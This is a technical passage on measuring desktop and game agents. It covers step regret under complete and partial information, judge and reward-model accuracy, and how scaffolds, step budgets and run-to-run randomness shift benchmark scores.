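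### Hidden and changing conditions on a desktop

Desktop tasks more often require the agent to find a fact than to discover a law of nature. In OSWorld 2.0's expense-claim task, the agent is given the goal and the instructions for the web portal, and only the correct amount is hidden. An agent can operate every application perfectly and still claim the wrong amount.

An agent may also fail to act on a fact it has found. The OSWorld 2.0 agent that filled its disk had already noticed how little space was left.

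Other tasks in that benchmark change while the agent is working. ARC-AGI-3 gives no practice at this, because a player who has understood a level can carry out a long plan without the goal changing. On a desktop, the agent has to keep checking for new information, which adds steps.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off between checking the inbox and redoing work. Suppose a task takes N steps, one important email arrives at a random moment, and the agent must redo any work it does between the email's arrival and its next inbox check. If the agent checks every k steps, it spends about N/k steps on checking and redoes about k/2 steps on average. The total, N/k + k/2, is smallest when k = √(2N). For a run of 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, that means checking about every 25 steps, which adds about 25 steps in total. An agent that checked only at the end would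 have to redo an average of 159 steps.

A person who already knows when the email will arrive needs to open the inbox only once, so an efficiency score based on that person's path would count the agent's other checks as waste.

Faults in the sandbox can look like planned changes to the task. If a website logs the agent out, this may be part of the test or just an expired session, and the agent has to deal with it either way. A reviewer needs a record of the planned events and their times to tell whether the agent missed a change or the environment broke.

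Testers could separate discovery from execution in desktop tasks, as Battleday and colleagues did in their games, by running each task twice from the same snapshot, once as written and once with the hidden fact in the instruction. On DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results differed by 73 percentage points between the two conditions. If an agent completed the expense claim nearly as often without the correct amount as with it, the search through the receipts would not be causing the failures.

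## Was each action the best one available?

An agent searching a pile of receipts for the right amount will open some irrelevant ones. A progress label shows that those steps didn't advance the task, but not whether a better action was available. To find out, a reviewer has to compare each action with the alternatives at that moment. Step regret measures how much worse the action was than the best one available, either in extra steps or in a lower chance of success.

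### Step regret on a complete map

Suppose testers have a complete map of a small program, with every state it can be in and the result of every action. Let d(s) be the smallest number of steps from state s to the goal. If an action takes the agent from s to s′, its regret is

r = 1 + d(s′) − d(s).

The 1 is the step the agent took, and d(s) − d(s′) is how much closer to the goal it got. Regret is 0 for a step along a shortest path, 1 for a step that changes nothing, and 2 for a step that takes one more step to undo. It can't be negative, because a single step can't shorten the remaining path by more than one.

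In an invented run, an agent takes six steps to turn off notifications in a program. The task needs only three: opening the settings window, clearing a checkbox and clicking Apply.

| Step | Action | Distance before | Distance after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the settings window | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Closes it by accident | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Opens it again | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Clicks an empty part of the window | 2 | 2 | 1 |
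| 5 | Clears the checkbox | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Clicks Apply | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The regrets add up to 3, which is also the number of steps taken minus the length of the shortest path. This holds for every successful run. If a run of n steps goes from state s₁ to state sₙ₊₁, then

Σₜ (1 + d(sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ)) = n + d(sₙ₊₁) − d(s₁) = n − d(s₁).

Every distance in the middle of the run is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, and d(sₙ₊₁) is 0 because the run ends at the goal. Whole-run efficiency scores are based on the same excess, but step regret divides it among the steps that caused it. In the example, accidentally closing the window in step 2 accounts for two of the three wasted steps. Reopening it in step 3 has no regret, because by then it was the best action available.

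The formula fails at dead ends. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file it was supposed to edit, no path leads to the goal and d(s′) is infinite. The deletion then has infinite regret, which makes any average that includes it infinite. The regret of each later step is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Measuring regret in chance of success avoids this. Let V(s) be the highest chance of success that any strategy could achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the highest chance after taking action a there. The regret of a is

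r = V(s) − Q(s, a).

If success was certain before the deletion, deleting the file has a regret of 1. Every later action has a regret of 0, because the task can no longer succeed. But harmless detours also have a regret of 0 unless they use up steps the agent needs, so testers may want to report both versions.

### What the agent could have known

A map shows where everything is, but an agent usually has to search for what it needs. Suppose it needs an option that has a 0.5 probability of being in menu A, 0.3 in menu B and 0.2 in menu C. Opening a menu takes one step, and clicking the option takes one more.

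| Location of the option | Probability | Steps if the agent tries A, B, C | Steps if it tries C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Menu B | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Menu C | 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.7** | **3.1** |

The best plan is to try the most likely menu first. Opening C first takes 0.4 more steps on average, even if the agent makes the best choices from then on, so that action has a regret of 0.4.

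Now suppose that the option was in C. On the complete map, the goal was two steps away both before and after the agent opened A, so the map formula gives that action a regret of 1. Opening B also gets a regret of 1. An agent that went straight to C would have no regret. A reviewer who relied on the map would therefore fault the agent that started with A and praise the one that got lucky, even though starting with A was the better choice because it would finish sooner over many such tasks.

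Even with the best order, the agent takes 0.7 more steps on average than the two it would need if it knew the location. No order can avoid these extra steps, because they come from missing information. An agent that starts with C takes 1.1 extra steps on average, of which 0.7 come from missing information and 0.4 from a poor choice. A test of the agent's decisions should count only the 0.4.

The same reasoning applies to checks that find nothing wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a file didn't save, and the agent has enough steps left to check and fix the problem, stopping without checking has a regret of 0.1, because it lowers the chance of success by that amount.

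*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) calculates this kind of regret exactly for 60 small text worlds. In one of them, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon head went onto a van on Saturday and the dancers go to the right gate. The agent can read records, including a notice that names the gate, and then travel back in time to make one change, but whatever it has read stays true.

There is a 30% chance that someone had already loaded the head. An agent that reads only the notice can go back, load the head itself and be certain of success. If it first looks at a photo of the hall taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still there, in which case the agent can no longer move it. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, a regret of 0.7. In the other 30% of cases the agent succeeds anyway, so a reviewer who judged only by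 the result would find no mistake.

Zhang's solver computes these values by working backwards from every possible ending. At each decision, it uses the value of the agent's best option, and it averages over whatever the agent can't control. The table shows results for the 30 worlds in which reading a particular record can do harm.

| Player | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 0% | 91% |
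| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Regret shows where the models went wrong, which success rates alone don't. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, at least 97% of the regret came from decisions to read a record. When Zhang changed the rule so that reading did no harm, the same three models played almost perfectly. Even the best strategy fails 9% of the time, so some failures involve no mistake.

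Even actions meant only to gather information can have consequences on a desktop. For example, opening an email may send a read receipt, and some download links work only once.

### Whose probabilities?

Calculating regret on the available information requires someone to supply the probabilities. Zhang states them in the task, so the agent and the solver use the same numbers. An agent on a real desktop isn't given such probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an option is in menu A.

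One possibility is to use the agent's own beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 2026) tried this with the model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate what the model believed about its position, they trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. They used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They then split the regret of each move into the same two parts as in the menu example.

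| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the choice, given the estimated belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Regret from uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| **Total** | **0.681** | **0.582** |

(Averages over 3,194 moves, in units of the inferred value.)

On this measure, reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, although the beliefs became less certain. But the estimates are unreliable. In states left out of their training data, the probes identified the model's exact position only 13.1% of the time after reasoning. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The model could also see the whole maze, so some of the measured uncertainty may come from the probes rather than the model. Outside testers can't use the method on closed models because they have no access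 to the models' internal activity.

Even with better probes, an agent that wrongly believes the option is probably in C would have no regret, by its own beliefs, when it opens C first. Measuring regret this way helps to separate bad decisions from bad beliefs, but as an overall grade it would not penalize ignorance.

Testers could instead estimate the probabilities from data, such as how often similar programs put the option in each menu. This would hold every agent to the same standard of reasonable knowledge. The standard would be unfair if the program had an unusual layout and the agent had seen a clue that the data left out.

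Evaluators must also decide what counts as available information. If an early screenshot showed the option in menu C but the scaffold has since dropped that screenshot from the prompt, the model may be choosing sensibly when it opens menu A, even though the agent as a whole has made a mistake. Anyone reporting a regret score therefore needs to state whose probabilities it uses and how much of the history those probabilities take into account.

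### Matching a stored action

The easiest way to estimate the best action is to take it from a recorded path, as static tests do. Once a person has recorded the path, a program can score thousands of answers against it in seconds.

The main problem with matching an agent's actions to a recorded path is that it rejects valid alternatives. If three routes are equally short and only one is recorded, an agent that chooses evenly among them will fail to match it two times out of three, although its regret is always 0. If the recorded path is not the shortest, an agent that copies it gets full marks for unnecessary steps, and one that finds a shortcut loses marks.

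*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OSWorld has no fixed correct paths to match against. OSWorld-Human later added reference paths, but these are better for comparing path lengths than for judging each click.

### Mapping every state

If a program is small enough, testers can build its complete map and calculate regret exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* uses maps of this kind to check levels for lucky wins, although the mapping software stops early if a level exceeds a time or size limit. The software identifies a state by its hidden variables as well as its picture, because two states can look the same but respond differently to the same action.

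A program could turn a complete map into distances by working backwards from the winning states. Those have a distance of 0, any other state with an action that leads to one of them has a distance of 1, and so on back to the start. Every move by every player would then have an exact regret. The designers don't use the maps to score moves, though, and such scores would have the hindsight problem. A new player has to press unfamiliar keys to learn what they do, and many of those presses would count as mistakes.

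*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an agent that builds a map as it plays. Without training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six early games. It did badly on levels with very large numbers of states, because the work grows in proportion to that number. The method also requires that an action always has the same result in the same state, and that the agent can see the whole state.

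A desktop meets neither requirement, and it has far too many states. A settings window with just 20 independent checkboxes has 2²⁰ possible combinations, more than a million. There are also far more possible clicks, since Rudakov and colleagues had to narrow down 4,096 on the games' small grid, while a 1920 × 1080 display has more than two million. They also had to mask the games' status bars, because the changing counters could make the same state look new, and a desktop clock would do the same.

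Testers could merge states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, such as the time or the position of a window, but they would need to know in advance which differences are irrelevant. A map that ignored all documents except the one in the task would assign no regret to an agent that deleted the others.

### Trying the alternatives from a snapshot

Testers don't need a map of the whole machine to compare a few actions at one moment. They can try them:

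1. Restore the machine to its state just before the step.
2. Take one of the candidate actions.
3. Let an agent continue until it finishes or runs out of steps, and have the checker score the result.
4. Repeat this several times for each candidate.

If k of n tries with action a succeed, its estimated chance of success is k/n. The estimated regret of the agent's choice is the highest estimate for any action tried minus the estimate for the action the agent chose.

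The estimates are noisy. The standard error of a success rate p over n tries is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.16 for a rate near one half and 10 tries. The standard error of the difference between two actions with such rates is about 0.22, so even a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take 200 tries for each action.

Picking the highest estimate also introduces a bias. Suppose three actions are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%. After 10 tries each, the highest of the three measured success rates will be about 63% on average. Whichever action the agent took will therefore appear to have a regret of about 0.13 on average, although its true regret is 0. Testers can avoid this bias by using one set of tries to pick the best action and a fresh set to measure its success rate.

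The method is also slow. With three candidate actions per step and 10 tries each, reviewing every step of a 50-step run requires 1,500 continuations. If each continuation takes another 25 steps on average, that makes 37,500 steps, or more than four days on one machine at 10 seconds per step. Testing only a few steps that a reviewer finds doubtful is more practical.

The results also depend on which agent continues the run. Opening a terminal may be the best action for an agent that writes good scripts but a poor one for an agent that doesn't. If the same agent continues, the test shows which action was best for that agent. A stronger agent gives a better estimate of the best possible result, but it may recover from a bad action so easily that every candidate action leads to success. Counting the extra steps it needed would then be more informative than counting successes.

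In either case, the comparison covers only the actions that somebody thought to include. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo changes on outside servers.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that part of this procedure works on a real desktop. In their November study, an agent proposed three actions at each step of an OSWorld task. The software saved the virtual machine, tried each action, recorded the actual screens one to three steps ahead and reset the machine. Fewer than 1% of the states in completed tasks differed between the trial and the live run, mostly because colors or advertisements on web pages had changed. The study left out nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or ran into websites' bot detection, so problems would probably be more common across the full benchmark.

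These trials were too short to estimate each action's chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues instead showed the screens to a language model and had it choose the best available action.

### Asking a judge or a reward model

A judge avoids most of this work because it only has to read the run. It can be a general language model or a reward model, which developers train to score agents' work. It is hard to know whether a judge's verdicts are right, and the available tests of judges mostly measure something other than whether they can tell if each action was the best one available.

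*CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, comes closest for desktop tasks. It calls a step correct if it raises the run's chance of success, incorrect if it lowers that chance and redundant if it does neither. If a step raises the chance from 50% to 60% when another would have raised it to 90%, it is correct by this definition but has a regret of 0.3.

The definition also depends on which agent's chance of success is meant, and it doesn't specify one. For an agent that plays perfectly on a fully known map, even the best action can only preserve the chance of success. An action can raise that chance only for an agent that might otherwise have done something worse, so a "correct" step is one that does better than what some ordinary agent would do on average.

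Annotators labeled 346 important steps from OSWorld runs, 182 of them good and 164 bad. They looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. They mostly left out redundant steps, which do less harm and are harder to identify reliably. A judge could therefore do well on the benchmark even if it can't spot redundant steps.

The best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, was right about 67.9% of the steps. Always answering "good" would have been right 52.6% of the time. Its errors depended on the prompt:

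| What GLM-4.5V saw | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run up to the step in question | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| The whole run | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |

When the judge was given the whole run, it caught more bad steps but also rejected more good ones. Hindsight could explain this, though the two prompts also differ in other ways. The shorter view is more appropriate for judging what the agent could have known, but with only that view, the judge missed more than half of the bad steps in this test.

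Judges are more reliable if they can decline to answer. The team combined three judgments from two models and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. By the benchmark's figures, this combination answered for about 45% of the steps and was correct on about 83% of those. Requiring agreement would therefore leave most of a typical run unscored. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

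In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) ask judges of web agents, among other things, whether the agent did the task optimally, taking only necessary actions. The judge chooses from four answers, ranging from "Complete Failure" to "Completely Optimal".

The results don't show how accurate the judges' answers on optimality are, because the human annotators labeled each of the 1,302 runs only for success, side effects and repetition. The optimality question also covers a whole run instead of a single action, and its scale mixes efficiency with success, so no rating fits an agent that made the best choice at every step but was unlucky.

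The results for the other questions suggest that optimality would be hard to judge. With the text listing of the final page, GPT-4o found 96.9% of the runs in which the agent repeated itself, and about 80% of its reports of repetition were correct. When it reported unnecessary actions that could have side effects, it was correct only 7.7% of the time. Repetition is visible in the record, whereas deciding that an action was unnecessary requires working out how the run would have gone without it.

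Training a model specifically to judge whole runs can make it more accurate. The reward model built by Song and colleagues takes a video of screenshots as input and is 84.7% accurate at judging whether a run succeeded, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. It can also mark the part of a run that conflicts with the instruction, which helps to find a mistake but doesn't show what the agent should have done instead, or whether the agent could have known.

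Nguyen and colleagues test whether a judge chooses better when it can see the consequences of each action. The figures below are success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B, which both proposed the actions and judged them. For the right-hand column, it also had a written guide to the task.

| What the judge saw besides the run so far and the proposed actions | Without a guide | With a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.4% | 57.4% |
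| A model's written prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| The actual screens, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

(Averages of three runs on 360 OSWorld tasks, with a budget of 50 steps.)

Without a guide, showing the judge the real future screens raised the success rate by about three points. With a guide, it made almost no difference, and written predictions seem to have made results worse. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real screens. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't tell whether the task was finished. The second most common was that the judge couldn't work out which action had advanced the task. The judge often chose to repeat an action that had already failed.

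This is a reason not to assume that the action a judge prefers is the best one. It doesn't directly measure how well judges rank actions, because nobody established which of the three proposals was best. The proposals may have been equally good at many steps, in which case no judge could have improved the result. Two or three steps may also be too few to reveal the difference. All the judges were Qwen models with no special training, so a stronger judge might make better use of the same screens.

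### Why chess engines can score every move

Chess engines already give players this kind of feedback. An engine estimates the value of the position after the best move and after the move the player made, and reports the difference. If the best move keeps an advantage worth 0.8 pawns and the actual move leaves the player 0.4 pawns behind, the move lost 1.2 pawns. This loss is a step regret measured in pawns, and its average over a game measures how accurately someone played.

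Chess has far too many positions to map completely, so engines search a selection of likely continuations and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Complete tables give the exact result of every move only in endgames with very few pieces. A useful measure of regret therefore requires a fast, accurate way to try moves and a good estimate of the value of the resulting positions, but not a full map.

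This is possible in chess because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a typical position has only a few dozen legal moves. An engine can also make a move and take it back almost instantly, so it can examine millions of positions per second. It plays much better than any human, so its estimates are a credible standard.

On a desktop, trying an action means running real software. Daytona takes 10.5 seconds to create a Windows sandbox from a snapshot, so one machine could start only about 8,000 trials a day. The results depend on page loads, remote servers and files that the agent hasn't seen. No agent is so much better than the ones under test that testers can use its choices as the standard, and the judges that would estimate the value of a half-finished task still make many mistakes.

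Hidden information also changes how to score an action fairly. A chess engine can judge a move by the true position because the player can see the whole board too. A desktop engine with access to the full state of the machine would go straight to menu C, so it could give too little credit to an agent that opened menu A as part of a sensible search. To judge that agent fairly, the engine would also need a separate record of what the agent had seen by then.

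Even in chess, the best move depends somewhat on who will play the moves that follow. An engine may recommend a sacrifice that works only if the player then finds ten difficult moves, when a simpler move would give most people a better chance of winning. Similarly, an agent that is weak at scripting may have a better chance of completing a task by a longer route if the shortest one requires a terminal.

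### What desktop benchmarks report

No published desktop benchmark appears to report whether each action was the best one available, though a less prominent one may exist. OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 score the result, OSWorld-Pro labels progress, and *CUARewardBench* labels selected steps as helpful or harmful. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses CUAStepBench, which labels every step of its runs and covers 177 applications. Labeling every step covers much more than labeling selected ones, but a label on the action the agent took doesn't by itself show how that action compares with the alternatives.

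The most direct way to fill the gap would be to build small desktop programs, as Zhang did with text worlds. The designers would know every state, tell the agent the relevant probabilities and calculate the regret of each click exactly. They could also check judges and snapshot trials against these exact values before using them on ordinary software, where no such values are available. An agent's regret in these programs might not predict its regret in a real office suite, which has far more options and no stated probabilities.

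## How the scaffold, the step budget and chance change the score

Success rates, step counts and regret all describe a model in a particular scaffold, with particular tools and a step limit. If testers change one of these conditions, the same model can go from failing a task every time to passing it easily. Scores also vary by chance when the conditions stay the same.

### One model, several scaffolds

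While preparing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of its public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, up from 0.0% without it. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without that scaffold.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from purpose-built scaffolds don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The tr87 result doesn't fit this conclusion well, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked on. The gains seem to carry over unpredictably, which is still a good reason not to credit them to the model.

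A harder dispute concerns scaffold features not built for the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty to ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and replace an overlong conversation with a summary, which the company calls compaction. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

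ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 private games.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's settings | Gap in points | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
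| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

(Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.)

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same reasoning setting, the gap between the scaffolds ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. The reasoning setting greatly affects the score in the standard scaffold but hardly changes it with OpenAI's settings, so any claim about how much reasoning helps this model needs to name the scaffold.

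ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold because it gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to choose what to write down. It expects a future general AI to manage under those conditions. OpenAI responds that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and that people use them that way. The Duke result doesn't settle the disagreement, because retained reasoning and compaction are general product settings that contain no strategy specific to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize will report both kinds of score.

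Scaffold labels matter for measuring progress. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. GPT-5.6 got its score in the standard scaffold, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The new model is still far better, but about 37 points of the apparent jump come from the change of scaffold.

A shared scaffold can also suit one model better than another. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran two models in four agent programs on 114 desktop tasks.

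| Agent program | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw (open source) | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent (open source) | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's scaffold and worst in the rival's. The two independent scaffolds ranked the models in opposite orders, but the gaps were only two and four tasks, which could be chance. Someone choosing a product should look at how each model does in its own developer's scaffold. For comparing the models themselves, using several shared scaffolds is safer than using one.

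### Where the step budget cuts a run off

A step budget turns slow success into failure. Let N be the number of steps an agent would need to complete a task, counted as infinite if it never would. Its success rate with a budget of B steps is then

S(B) = P(N ≤ B),

and a published score is one point on that curve. Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results includes several agents at more than one budget.

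| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B | 46.9% | 48.0% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |

AutoGLM-OS-9B scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 15-step limit but ten points lower with a 50-step limit. AutoGLM can also act by writing code, so it may do more in each step. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in score when the limit rises from 50 to 100 steps is probably random variation between runs, since the higher limit doesn't affect a run that ends before step 50.

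Testers can draw the whole curve of tasks completed against step budget from one set of long runs by counting the tasks completed by each step, as long as the agent doesn't hurry because it knows its budget. In the Odysseys web tasks, Jang and colleagues' curves climb between about 20 and 70 steps and flatten after 80. Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the limit of its ability, however. It was still working on 39% of tasks at the 100-step cutoff, and it completed far more of them when the researchers raised the limit to 200. A Qwen 3.5 model did not benefit in the same way. A larger budget also wouldn't help with some of GPT-5.4's worst failures, in which it wrote a detailed, sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps.

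The cutoff also lowers the average number of steps. Opus 4.6's average of 81.3 counts each cut-off run as 100 steps. If those runs had needed 150 steps each, the average would be about 101. A smaller step budget therefore makes a slow agent look more efficient.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completes about 14% of tasks whether the budget is 150, 300 or 500 steps, probably because it usually stops by itself, after 95 steps on average in the 500-step runs. Claude models complete more tasks but produce many more output tokens. Opus 4.7 completes 18.2% with about 150,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.8 completes 20.6% with about 225,000, compared with 37,000 tokens for GPT-5.5.

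From these figures, *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that each extra percentage point at the top takes 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as each earlier point. The estimate follows a line connecting three different models, so it doesn't show how many more tokens any one of them would need to gain a point. The extra tokens make much less difference to partial credit, where GPT-5.5 scores 49.5% and Opus 4.7 scores 48.9%.

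The same 500-step budget allows different amounts of work depending on what counts as a step. When Opus 4.7 could make several tool calls per step, it averaged 597 calls in 161 steps and completed 18.2% of tasks. With one call per step, it averaged 318 steps and completed 13.9%. A 300-step limit would have cut off many of the single-call runs and probably few of the multi-call runs.

### Screen or command line

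An agent with a command line can often complete a task without the graphical interface. Epoch AI estimates that almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of that interface, based on one reviewer's sorting of every task and a second reviewer's check of a random sample. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension through the menus or with a single terminal command. Leaving code tools out of the scaffold doesn't always stop agents from bypassing the interface. Epoch AI found that some agents without such tools still downloaded Python packages to edit spreadsheets.

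Li and colleagues tested this directly by running GPT-5.5 on the OSWorld tasks with two different agents. One used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, while the other never saw the screen and used shell commands, code and a programming interface to the browser.

| Tasks | Success without the screen | Success with the screen | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
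| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| **All** | **79.1%** | **77.3%** | **14.3** | **29.0** |

An agent that couldn't see the screen completed nearly four-fifths of a benchmark designed around it. This suggests that Epoch AI's estimate was too low, at least for an agent that can also control the browser through code. The difference in success rates is too small to show which method is better. GPT-5.5 also judged the results in place of OSWorld's own checkers. People reviewed its verdicts, but it may have been too strict with the screen-based agent on impossible tasks.

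The step counts differ much more. An agent with a terminal can change a whole file with one command, whereas an agent without one needs a screenshot for every few clicks. So the difference in their step counts mostly reflects the value of the terminal and is a poor measure of how well either agent chose its actions.

When a task can be done through either code or the screen, models choose differently. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those and about 37% to the screen. The benchmark therefore tested mainly scripting in GPT-5.5 and a mix of scripting and screen use in Opus 4.7.

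WeaveBench's own tasks require both the command line and the screen. An agent might have to play a game to find a bug and then fix the source code. Opus 4.7 completed 35.1% of the tasks with both, 3.5% with only the command line and 1.8% with only the screen. The screen-only score is partly due to the scaffold, because the screenshots exceeded the model's input limit before the task was over.

The tool names in a log can also misrepresent how much an agent works through the screen. GPT-5.5 took screenshots through shell commands 2.2 times as often as through the screenshot tool, and it sometimes moved the mouse by script. Screen work made up 33.9% of its calls when counted by tool name, but 62.9% when Li and colleagues classified them by what each call did.

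### The luck of the tasks

Suppose an agent completes 20% of 108 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the work we care about, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.2 × 0.8/108) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has 36.9% at its "high" reasoning setting and 33.3% at the next setting up. It would be a mistake to conclude from that gap that extra reasoning hurts.

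Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely, because the tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. Let b be the number that only agent A completes and c the number that only agent B completes. McNemar's test uses

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose A completes 22 of the 108 tasks and B completes 14. If 10 tasks went only to A and 2 only to B, χ² is 5.3, which is decent evidence that A is better. If 20 went only to A and 12 only to B, χ² is 2.0, and the same eight-task lead could easily be luck. A reader needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

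### When the same agent tries again

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks removes the luck of the tasks but not the randomness of the model and the machine. If the agent completes task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of its score across reruns is

√(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/N.

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the variation in score between runs. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, independently, and the results of the other 88 are certain, the score will have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points.

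In measurements from 2026, agents' total scores changed little between runs, but their results on individual tasks were less consistent. Guan and colleagues ran several agents twice on 278 short web tasks, and no total moved by more than 1.4 points. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini passed at least once using browser tools, however, it failed one in ten on the other run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, the scores from five runs of GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

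The spread is wider on OSWorld. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. Scores on long tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-claim task on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, because an early mistake affects every later step.

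Most entries on the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard come from a single run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 does not show how much scores vary between runs. Entries with repeated runs have standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.2 points.

A user who gives an agent the same job every week wants it to succeed every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also measured how often agents succeeded in all three runs, and varied the conditions to see what made the agents unreliable.

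| Agent | Average success in one run | Success in all three | All three, with cosmetic screen changes | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on 35% of them. The actual figure is higher, 61.2%, because the model passes many tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time. Clearer instructions helped all three agents, but the researchers could see the evaluation scripts when they wrote the instructions, so part of the gain may come from the instructions revealing what the scripts check.

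Setting a model's temperature to 0, which turns off its random choice of words, does not reliably make its results consistent. It raised the three-run success of the small models OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 by about five points each but lowered that of a Qwen model by about the same amount. All three models still failed on some repeats.

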